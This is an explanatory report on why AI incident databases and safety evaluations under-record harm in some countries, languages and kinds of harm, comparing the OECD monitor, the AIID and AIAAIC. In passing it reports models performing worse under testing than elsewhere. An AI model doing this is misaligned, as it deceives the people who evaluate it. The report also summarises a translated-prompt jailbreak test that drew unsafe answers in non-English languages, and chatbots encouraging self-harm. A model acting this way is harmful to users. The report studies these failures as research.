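# Coverage bias in AI incident reporting and evaluation across models and markets

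## Why recorded AI harm differs from actual AI harm

Coverage is the share of AI use or AI harm in a setting that reporting, testing or auditing picks up, and coverage bias is a systematic difference in coverage between settings. A setting is a combination of model, country, language and use, so a chatbot that answers medical questions in Swahili in Tanzania and in English in Ohio is operating in two settings. Most of what people know about AI harm comes from reporters who follow up complaints, laboratories that test models, and inspectors who examine systems already in use. Each of them works in a particular country and language, usually on a well-known company's product. Harm that happens elsewhere can go unobserved, and the statistics then give a distorted picture of where harm occurs.

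The vocabulary for AI harm comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its experts and member governments deliberated for over 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

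The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of incidents that contributors submit and editors check. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reproduces its definition of an incident, which includes alleged harm and near harm. A driverless car that stops just short of a pedestrian is therefore a hazard for the OECD but can be an incident for the AIID. Alleged harm has to count in practice, since newspapers report allegations long before a court settles them, if one ever does. In this report, "incident" includes alleged harm but not near misses, which count as hazards.

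The choice of database alone greatly changes the number of recorded incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which sorts news stories automatically, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

### Records, evaluations and audits

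An incident record describes an actual or alleged event. It can show that a kind of harm occurs outside the laboratory, who suffered it and how the company responded. It cannot show how often that harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar events went unrecorded or how many uses passed without trouble. Mengesha and colleagues treat database totals as a lower bound on harm, but this bound is not firm, because the databases include allegations and duplicates. Richards and colleagues, who analysed 962 AIID incidents, say the set is neither complete nor representative. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, says its counts should not be used to estimate prevalence or a given vendor's risk, because its largest block of records comes from a single research site.

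Slow harms are the most under-recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases define an incident as a single event, so damage that accumulates rarely qualifies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which reviewed 1,331 incidents, found that children's growing emotional dependence on chatbots is probably under-counted for this reason, unlike shocking messages.

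An evaluation tests a model under controlled conditions, typically with a fixed list of prompts and a rule for grading the answers. The tester knows how many chances the model had to fail, so they can calculate a failure rate, and they can run the test before anyone gets hurt. But test conditions differ from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in the world and that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure. Experiments have also found models performing worse in tests than they do elsewhere.

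An audit is a structured, independent examination of a particular system that produces documented findings. Auditors can study a hiring tool as an employer actually runs it and find harm that its victims cannot notice, such as a pattern across thousands of rejected applicants who each saw one refusal. Their findings hold for that system in that period, and applying them to other systems requires further argument. Auditors also need access. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off here, because the operator holds the best data and also has the greatest interest in the outcome. The paper's example is a safety study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Waymo's mileage logs made a proper comparison with human drivers possible, but its involvement is also why outsiders would want to replicate the study.

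### The three factors behind a count

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur: users, conversations, automated decisions, miles driven. Recording probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in a given database. It bundles several steps, since somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and publish an account that the database then picks up. For any setting:

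**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording probability**

The equation holds on average, almost by definition, if each harm enters the database at most once. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix these three quantities. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with theirs, give the same warning in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

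Two invented countries show what the mixing does.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 million |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 30 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Recording probability | 20% | 1% |
| Records | 200 | 15 |

Country B suffers 60% of the harm but supplies 7% of the records. It has half as many users as Country A, three times the risk per user, and a twentieth of the probability that a harm is recorded, so its record count is 0.075 times A's. Someone who saw only the counts would think B was 13 times safer. Dividing by the number of users corrects for B's smaller user base, but doesn't separate risk from recording probability. A then has 2 records per million users and B has 0.3, so B still looks almost seven times safer, although its users face greater risk.

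*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) draws on 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals. The researchers could divide each hospital's reports by its admissions, a better denominator than AI researchers usually have. Reporting rates showed no association with mortality (a correlation of −0.01). They were somewhat higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The last two correlations are weak, and mortality is only a rough measure of safety, but the researchers advise against judging hospitals by their reporting rates. *Getting the whole story* likewise describes reported incidents as often reflecting a hospital's reporting culture more than its pattern of unsafe care.

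The 20-fold gap between A and B is invented, but medicine gives a sense of how much recording probabilities can differ. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a study from Ghana, cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries in which voluntary reporting systems missed a median of 94% of adverse reactions. The middle half of those estimates ran from 82% to 98%, which puts the recording probability between 2% and 18%, even though the field has decades of practice and a dedicated regulator in most countries.

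Reporting also differs between companies under the same law. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional reports, simply because it learns of more of them.

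Changes in how often people use chatbots can be just as misleading. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations involved someone seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. The conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33%. AIID entries for such cases rose sixfold over the same period, from 2 to 12, which tracks neither the growth in total harm nor the fall in the rate.

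By those estimates, the database held about one entry per million bad responses in 2024. This low ratio is partly to be expected, because most such responses lead to no visible injury and no news story. The estimates rely on figures that OpenAI published for ChatGPT and that the researchers extended to its rivals. When they allowed for the uncertainty, their simulation gave 59% weight to exposure rising while risk fell.

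### Choosing a yardstick

A set of records can only be skewed relative to some baseline. Country B has 7% of the records and a third of the users, so its share of the records looks low compared with its share of users, but that is one of several possible baselines.

| Yardstick | Country A | Country B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 120 million | 480 million | 80% |
| Users | 100 million | 50 million | 33% |
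| AI systems in service | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| Expected severity (harms × average loss) | $10 million | $0.75 million | 7% |

B is grossly under-recorded relative to its population, and less so relative to its number of users. Relative to the number of systems in service, B is slightly over-recorded, because one imported chatbot with 50 million users counts as a single system. Relative to expected severity in dollars, there is no skew if the average victim loses $10,000 in A and $500 in B. That last result is troubling, since losing $500 may hurt a poor household more than losing $10,000 hurts a rich one. Lin and colleagues are right that "the denominator defines the question", because choosing one involves a judgement about what matters.

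The right measure of harm depends on its purpose. A regulator deciding whether a product is defective needs harm per use, while a health ministry planning services for victims needs total harm. Population is a fair starting point for asking whose harms go unrecorded. Expected severity suits a body that must ration investigations. Record counts are a poor substitute because they can hide the scale of an incident. For example, *The Agent Incident Registry* gives a malware campaign one record however many victims it had.

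Whether a database "over-represents" a company also depends on what the company's incident count is compared with. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented, and notes that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company filing with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That count is extreme relative to the number of AI companies in the world, but it might be proportionate, or even too low, relative to the number of conversations people have with each company's products.

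In drug safety, a second source of evidence helps narrow the explanations for a gap in reporting. Africa has close to a fifth of the world's people, yet *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* found that it supplied 1.02% of global adverse-reaction reports for 54 medicines. Africans may take fewer of those medicines, which would make population the wrong basis for comparison. They may also have a lower risk of reactions, or their reactions may be recorded less often. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* cites an assessment of 43 studies in which hospital admissions due to drug reactions were about as frequent in developing countries as in developed ones. Lower risk per patient is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the gap must come mostly from differences in exposure and recording, though these figures do not show how much each contributes.

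### Uneven coverage and misleading coverage

Comparing coverage with a chosen benchmark shows whether it is uneven. Whether that unevenness misleads depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, but people often assume that uneven coverage is misleading without giving an argument.

Some conclusions can be drawn even when coverage is very uneven. A single well-documented case from any setting is enough to show that a harm can happen. Trends within one setting can also be informative if the recording probability stays constant. If the risk in Country B doubled while its recording probability stayed at 1%, its records would rise from 15 to 30, showing the doubling even though the first year's count missed 1,485 harms. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason. But a constant recording probability is a demanding condition. Reports to the English hospital system rose from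 66,931 in its first years, 2003 to 2005, to over a million in 2013 alone as more staff began to use it, so the increase is not evidence of a collapse in safety.

A third possibility, that models fail about equally often in every language, does not hold for at least one model. If it did, English tests would be enough for everyone, and the lack of Yoruba tests would be unfair but would not affect the estimate of harm. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English and 35 to the 375 translated prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the prompts and graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The results are still enough to reject the assumption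 that a clean English result carries over to other languages for this model. Gaikwad compares the problem to pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people and which missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Rankings of countries, companies or languages are the most fragile conclusions, because they require that harms be equally likely to be recorded for everything ranked, or that the likelihood be known for each. If every country's press missed harms that develop slowly to the same degree, comparisons between countries might be fair while the overall picture of AI harm remained badly wrong.

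### Why missing records are not evidence of safety

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check whether a gap in an incident database means that no incidents occurred. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID over 85 months. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months, while the state's files had between 1 and 22 collisions every month. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123), and shifting one to allow for reporting delays did not produce a good match. Many of the collisions were presumably too minor for the news, but the AIID series also included some crashes outside California, which should have made empty months less likely.

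Where recording is poor, one should expect an empty record whether or not people are being hurt, and the equation above can be used to work out how much weight such a record deserves. If each of the two invented countries has a province with 2 million users, the expected numbers are 20 harms and 4 records in A's province, and 60 harms but only 0.6 records in B's. If harms are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no records is about 2% in A's province and 55% in B's. An empty record from A's province would cut the odds that the risk there is at its usual level, rather than half that level, to about a seventh of what they were. An empty record from B's would cut the corresponding odds only to about three quarters.

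Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same behaviour for safety tests. A model might produce nothing harmful on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench. That clean result multiplies the odds that the model's failure rate is 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 200, by 0.07, which is strong reassurance. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, by 0.77. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, and rescoring the test afterwards cannot add evidence that it did not collect.

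Abraham and colleagues label the lowest rung of their scale of AI risks "No Evidenced Occurrence" and tell readers to interpret it as an absence of evidence. Mengesha and colleagues tell analysts to leave a harm unclassified, rather than enter a zero, when experts cannot agree on its size or when their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

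## How a harm becomes a database entry

A harm has to get through several steps before it appears in a database, and failing at any one of them keeps it out. Mengesha and colleagues set out six:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
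5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Some harms pass easily. A chatbot in the United States gives a shocking reply, the reply goes viral and the company issues a statement. A driverless car kills someone and a regulator investigates. Mengesha and colleagues give both as examples of a high chance of inclusion. They give a moderate chance to algorithmic bias that comes out through a lawsuit or an academic survey. Their example of a low chance is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes, until a new system replaces it and nobody has ever named the pattern. Spelled out stage by stage, the chatbot and the credit model look roughly like this:

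| Stage | Shocking chatbot reply, US | Credit-scoring model, non-English-speaking country |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user sees it at once | Each applicant sees one refusal |
| Attribution | Obvious | A refusal could have many causes |
| Recording | Screenshots | The lender's own files, if it keeps them |
| Disclosure | It spreads online and the company comments | No applicant can afford to sue and no journalist takes it up |
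| Capture | English-language news covers it | Somebody would have to find and translate a local report |
| Scope | One event with a date | A pattern spread over years |

### Where harms drop out

Detection fails most often when the people affected never see the system. A recent AIID entry covers a claim that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, who would have been unlikely to complain about a score they didn't know existed. People can also be unaware that their data has leaked. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry about South Korean parole records whose masked personal details could be recovered with AI tools or by copying and pasting. The records of 507 people were exposed for more than a year before the justice ministry removed the files.

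An AI system's role in a harm is hard to recognize when the harm seems to have another cause. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. People who have just been through an earthquake can easily overlook a warning that never arrived. Similarly, a patient who has a stroke during sinus surgery is unlikely to suspect the navigation software. Both cases reached the AIID about three years after the events, in a batch described in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Victims of driverless cars and chatbots rarely have this problem, because they know an AI system was involved.

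Whether a harm gets recorded depends on institutions. A wrongful arrest leaves police and court files. Such files presumably helped a 2021 arrest in Maryland, allegedly based on a facial recognition lead, enter the AIID five years later. Mengesha and colleagues place harms in unregulated fields, where there is little or no institutional record, among the least likely to be included. Poor and remote communities are the most affected by this gap.

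Incidents go undisclosed when the people who hold the records want to keep them private. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points out that companies have little reason to publish problems they find during product design and testing, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission tend to hide it. Governments may suppress cases related to terrorism. Even after an incident becomes public, companies add little to the public record. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 reports AIID editors had tagged as responses to incidents were not official responses from a responsible developer or deployer. Many were reactions from victims, legislators or other outsiders. Reporting laws could force more disclosure, but reports to regulators do not necessarily become public.

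The first four stages happen before any database is involved. Capture and scope depend on how each database works, and AIM and the AIID work very differently.

### How the losses compound

If 80% of harms pass each of six stages in one setting and 40% do in another, 26% of the harms reach the database in the first setting and 0.4% in the second. A twofold difference at each stage becomes a 64-fold difference in the database. These rates are invented, but they show that a large gap can arise without disastrous losses at any single stage. Pass rates of about 76% and 46% at every stage would be enough to produce the 20-fold gap between the invented Countries A and B.

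Fixing one stage of a bad process achieves little. If the database had perfect access to the world's news, so that every harm in the 40% setting passed the capture stage, the share of harms recorded would rise only from 0.4% to 1%.

The calculation treats the stages as independent, which is a simplification. A victim with a lawyer is more likely to learn that software was involved, obtain the records and interest a reporter. Suppose that half the harms in the worse setting have an 80% chance of passing each stage and the other half have no chance. The average chance at each stage is still 40%, but 13% of harms now reach the database instead of 0.4%. All of them come from the first half, so the database contains nothing about the other half despite the much higher total.

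### How AIM sorts the news

AIM automates capture and scope. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process that has been in place since November 2024:

1. AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
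2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events whose summaries seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If no article describes an incident or hazard, the event is out.
4. A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in the country, type of harm and other labels.
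5. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether to merge it with any of them.

The first step misses harms that news reports don't attribute to AI. If a newspaper reports that a welfare office has cut off hundreds of families but doesn't mention an algorithm, Event Registry has no basis for tagging the story as being about AI, so it never reaches the language models.

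AIM collects articles for four days after an event, to capture the peak of press coverage. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. An AI harm can stay in the news for years, with the first report followed by a lawsuit, a settlement and articles about the wider trend, so the same harm may be recorded more than once. The merging step should catch some of these repeats, but duplicates remain common.

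A database can also merge separate events into one entry. One entry dated 1 December 2026 combines a test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in Britain with real attacks on Canadian government services. Another entry with the same date covers an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks, apparently part of the same story. A reader who counts entries would probably count the Canadian breach twice, and would count the British test as harm.

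Other entries describe no harm. In April 2026 the OECD's monitor labelled a South Korean brokerage's use of AI to block suspicious transactions an "AI incident", on the grounds that the system had helped prevent harm. By November, a category called "beneficial use" had appeared in the explanations attached to entries. It should cover such cases, but the methodology page does not list it. Plans can also count as hazards, as when the monitor classified an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit as one.

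Country labels need similar care, because one mistake can distort the record of a country with few entries. In the Slovenian paper *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), who helped to build AIM, searched it for incidents connected with Slovenia. They found two, one of which was about Microsoft's carbon emissions. The software had linked it to Slovenia because an article said that Microsoft used more electricity than the country did.

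The change of method in November 2024 makes AIM's totals hard to compare over time. The earlier system used a smaller language model trained on 1,762 examples. In tests it found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the items it flagged were incidents, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. But incidents made up 72% of the test examples and only a tiny share of real news, so false alarms were probably a much larger share of what it flagged in practice. The system chose the right type of harm only 57% of the time.

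Grobelnik and colleagues reported 12,883 incidents and hazards by the end of August 2024. In late April 2026 the total was about 14,557. That is an increase of fewer than three a day, although the OECD's lowest figure for new entries is about ten a day. Most likely, many old entries disappeared when the OECD re-sorted its archive with the new method. A change in software can therefore cause a jump or dip in AIM's historical series.

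### Which news AIM covers

The OECD does not publish a list of the languages or outlets that AIM covers. The current methodology page refers only to "reputable international news outlets" and to Event Registry processing more than 150,000 articles a day. The note on the older method gives the same figure but specifies that the articles are in English. The current page drops the word "English" without naming other languages or announcing a change. The OECD's launch announcement instead described 150,000 news *sources* and over a million stories a day.

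Recent entries suggest that AIM's coverage extends beyond the large English-language outlets. In November 2026 the OECD's listing included a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli and a Bulgarian ombudsman's objections to automated reviews of disability decisions. The December entries included a fake photograph of an ailing Egyptian actress. These local stories may well have come from non-English articles, but English-language outlets in those countries could also have supplied them. AIM was documented as English-based until late 2024, and its language coverage since then appears to be undocumented.

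To balance its sources, AIM ranks outlets by their standing in their own country when it picks three articles to describe an event, so a leading Kenyan newspaper is not ranked against *The New York Times*. But this affects only how AIM describes events already in its system, and doesn't add harms that no monitored outlet reported.

The OECD plans to accept direct submissions to AIM and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Harms could then be recorded without a news story, although court rulings will over-represent places where victims can afford to sue.

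### How people build the AIID

The AIID relies on people for the last two stages. Contributors submit news articles and, less often, academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Editors then decide whether the material describes a discrete incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest.

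That is an average of 40 submissions per named contributor, but Richards and colleagues, using data from March 2025, found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former AIID editors. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for more articles about an incident when the coverage no longer added anything or when they ran out of time.

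Most contributors find incidents by chance while reading an article, according to the AIID's correspondence with them. Others search with keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate. Richards and colleagues estimate that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reaches the database, so the interests of a few people can shape what it contains. For example, seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. The researchers suspect that this focus partly reflects the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

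AI-generated videos around Kosovo's elections led Atherton, who edits the AIID, to search the country's local press and work backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The search shows that these harms passed the first four stages and were lost at capture. Local journalists had already noticed the videos, connected them with AI and published stories, but the database missed them because no contributor was reading the Kosovo press. Nobody knows how many other countries have published incidents that remain uncollected. The AI Incident Database (2026) added several Croatian cases from 2023 and 2024 in an earlier batch that year, so a year with few entries can gain more later.

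Language was once a formal barrier to reporting, and until August 2022 all AIID reports were in English. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. The website itself was available only in English and Spanish, partly because translating menus and buttons took time and partly because McGregor and Varela did not trust machine translation in the languages it handled worst. Even between Spanish and English, the translations in their tests were understandable but awkward. As a warning, they described how Google Lens had translated the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister as an obscenity.

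Two and a half years later, Richards and colleagues found that the AIID's reports still came almost exclusively from English-language media. Accepting reports in Yoruba makes no difference unless someone reads the Yoruba press, recognises an AI incident, knows the AIID exists and submits a report. The Kosovo entries suggest that a few hours of deliberate searching can improve a neglected country's coverage more than accepting reports in its language.

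### Why the counts differ

AIM held about six times as many incidents as the AIID when Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, but this does not mean that it finds six times as many real cases. By early December, AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards had reached about 19,500 and was growing by roughly 28 entries a day, while the AIID had added fewer than two a day between May and July.

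Mengesha and colleagues tested this on one narrow subject, US chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model selected the matching entries, and the researchers inspected them.

| | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 8 | 77 | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases after inspection | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

AIM had over six times as many matching entries as the AIID in 2025, but only half as many individual cases. The other AIM entries were duplicates or general stories about the dangers of chatbots. Six of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025 were not about single cases either. Three were reports of safety tests and three were composite accounts of many cases. These numbers are small. Chatbot suicides also attract unusually heavy and prolonged coverage, which a four-day window handles badly, so AIM may do better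 on stories that the press covers only once.

Deciding what counts as one entry is a problem in both databases. The AIID created one entry when Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, but several of the Kosovo entries cover a single video each. Mengesha and colleagues used their software to estimate that between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations lay behind the 12 AIID entries, almost all of them from two of the composite accounts.

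These differences affect research that uses the databases. AIM supplied 86% of the incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, and the AIID less than 4%. That study removed duplicates and had people code every incident, which addresses some of AIM's faults but not the gaps in its news sources. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* excluded AIM because of its automatic sorting and broad definition, and instead used the AIID and AIAAIC, another hand-edited collection. Combining the databases does not solve the problem of missing harms either, because both depend mainly on the press and probably draw on many of the same sources.

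### Why slow harms rarely become events

Single-event definitions partly explain why gradual harms are missing. AIAAIC's goes furthest, describing an incident as "sudden". The OECD's definition explicitly includes a "circumstance or series of events", which could cover a credit model that disadvantages a neighbourhood for ten years. But the OECD's monitor, AIM, has difficulty capturing such harms because it collects material through Event Registry, which looks for clusters of articles about the same event, and newspapers have no particular day on which to report a gradual harm.

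Slow harms do enter incident databases when a sudden event draws attention to them. On 1 December 2026, AIM added an incident about a lawsuit by parents from eight states, which alleged that Google's Gemini tools were eroding pupils' critical thinking in US schools. Any such damage would have built up over months or years. Other diffuse harms enter the databases through an official's warning or a new report. In April, for example, AIM recorded a hazard after the British government raised its estimate of carbon emissions from AI data centres more than a hundredfold, though the emissions themselves had not suddenly changed.

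Such an entry usually carries the date of the lawsuit or report, and a single entry may represent millions of people. More importantly, someone has to file the lawsuit or publish the report. Countries with class actions, active ombudsmen, well-funded researchers and investigative newspapers have many ways to turn a gradual harm into news. The applicants in the credit-scoring example have none of these, so databases that under-record slow harms also under-record harms in places with weak institutions.

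Harms can also stop being news because they have become common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses AIID data in an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposing effects. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while routine failures attract less coverage than the first ones did. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger, though it does not measure either. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage. That could mean that the harm has become rarer, that other harms have grown faster or that editors have lost interest, and coverage alone does not show which. The OECD described AIM in April as a monitor of incidents and hazards, but now calls it, more accurately, a "media discourse monitor".

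## Which countries and companies appear in the records

African countries account for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and about 4.2% of those in the AIID for February 2020 to July 2026, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, about 18% of the world's population. Africa's share of incidents in AIM is therefore about a fourteenth of its share of the world's population, and its share in the AIID is a little under a quarter.

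Africa's share of AI use would be a fairer yardstick than its share of population, because exposure to AI differs between populations. Medical research is a rough proxy for AI activity. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 8,532 registered studies of AI in healthcare and placed 2.2% of them in Africa. Africa's share of everyday AI use could be much higher, because people can use a chatbot with only a phone, without the research hospital that a clinical trial needs. The table shows how much the choice of yardstick affects the result. A value of 1 means that Africa's share of the records matches its share of the yardstick.

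| Yardstick | Africa's share | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 18% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| AI use, if Africans use AI half as much per person as the world average | 9% | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| AI use, if they use it a quarter as much | 4.5% | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| AI healthcare trials | 2.2% | 0.59 | 1.9 |

AIM under-represents Africa by every benchmark in the table. Africa's share of the AIID would be about right if Africans used AI a quarter as much as the average person, but it is too high by the standard of clinical trials. AI companies hold counts of users or conversations by country for their own products, and these counts could replace the table's two hypothetical rows.

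Even good data on AI use would measure exposure to only some harms. Iradukunda reports that most of the African incidents involve deepfakes, scams and other harms spread through information. Someone can lose money to a cloned voice without ever using a chatbot, and the scammer may live on another continent. The number of people with a phone or a social media account is probably a better measure of exposure to these harms than the number of AI users, and it would put Africa's expected share of incidents closer to its share of population.

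### How much of the gap comes from the databases

Iradukunda calls the gap structural and does not blame the databases. The AIID's editors scan African news sources and fact-checking services, but they can record only what somebody has made public, and few organisations in Africa monitor AI harm. Diffuse harms and harms inside institutions are the hardest to discover. In this view, deepfakes dominate the African records because they are easy to spot.

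Africa's share of entries is three times as large in the AIID as in AIM. Both databases draw on public reports, so the difference suggests that publication is not the only obstacle to an incident being recorded. Part of the difference comes from what each database counts as an entry. Applying the two percentages to the totals that Mengesha and colleagues found earlier in 2026 gives about 120 African incidents in AIM and 60 in the AIID. AIM therefore probably has more African entries than the AIID, and its percentage is low because it has so many entries from everywhere else, including duplicates of heavily covered stories. The rest of the difference may come from the AIID's deliberate searches of African sources, which are not part of AIM's automatic process.

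The 14-fold gap between Africa's share of the world's population and its share of AIM has two parts. Africa's share of the AIID is about three times its share of AIM, and its share of the world's population is about four times its share of the AIID. The first difference must come from how the databases collect and count incidents, since both cover the same world. The second is harder to explain. It could reflect less AI use, less risk per use, harms that nobody published, or published harms that the AIID's editors missed. The Kosovo search found a series of incidents that local journalists had already reported, which suggests that missed publications could account for a substantial part of the second difference.

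The prevalence of deepfakes and scams also supports the structural argument less than it first appears to. *Whose Risks Count?* classed 43% of the 9,001 incidents it merged from three databases as malicious use, so such cases are common throughout the records. Fact-checkers spend much of their time on fake videos, so an editor who relies on them for African material will find many fake videos, whatever other harms are occurring.

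The argument is much stronger for harms that take an investigation to uncover. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report on how Boko Haram, a jihadist group active around Lake Chad, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely available models to plan attacks and design weapons. Scanning the Nigerian press would not have revealed this before somebody investigated it. Uncovering a lender's biased credit model or a ministry's faulty welfare software would take similar work, and the databases cannot replace that work with better press searches.

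### The United States, China, India and Latin America

For other regions, the clearest figures come from AIAAIC, the other hand-edited database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted the database's 905 incidents by country as of May 2024. The last column of the table below divides those counts by approximate populations.

| Country | Incidents | Share of total | Incidents per million people |
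|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.9 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.04 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 0.015 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.4 |

Another 47 entries carry the label "Global" or "USA; Global". All remaining countries and combinations of countries share 283 entries, or 31%.

Relative to population, the United States has over 80 times as many entries as India. Some of that gap comes from labelling, because AIAAIC's country field can mean either where a system came from or where it mainly had its effects. *Whose Risks Count?* describes changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. A database could reasonably list that incident under the United States, where Google is based, or under Turkey, where the publishers lost readers. Since American companies make so many of the products, a field that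 mixes origin with effect will overstate how much of the harm Americans suffer.

Britain's rate is close to the American rate even though few of the best-known AI companies are British. This suggests that company location only partly explains the rates, and that having an English-language press with many technology reporters also matters a lot. India has a large English-language press but the lowest rate in the table, so publishing in English is not enough by itself to produce a high rate.

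Low AI activity probably doesn't explain China's small share. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* attributes 21% of AI healthcare trials to East Asia, predominantly China, while China accounts for only 5.9% of AIAAIC's incidents. Language, state control of the press and database maintainers' unfamiliarity with Chinese products are plausible reasons, though nobody appears to have measured their relative importance. By the same proxy, India would be over-represented, with 2.3% of incidents when all of South Asia runs only 1.0% of the trials. Given India's population of over 1.4 billion, this probably reflects the weakness of clinical trials as a proxy for AI activity more than any real over-representation.

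No Latin American country was among AIAAIC's top seven labels, so each had at most 18 incidents. However, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the region's public sector, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026).

These figures are more than two years old, and newer studies often do not answer the question. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, did not code the country of its 1,331 incidents, and it cautions against treating its percentages as global.

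### What newspapers in six countries cover

By May 2024, the eight websites that had supplied the most reports to the AIID were all American or British, led by *The Guardian* with 143. If newspapers elsewhere focus on different harms, a database built from these sources will be skewed in the kinds of harm it records as well as in the countries it covers.

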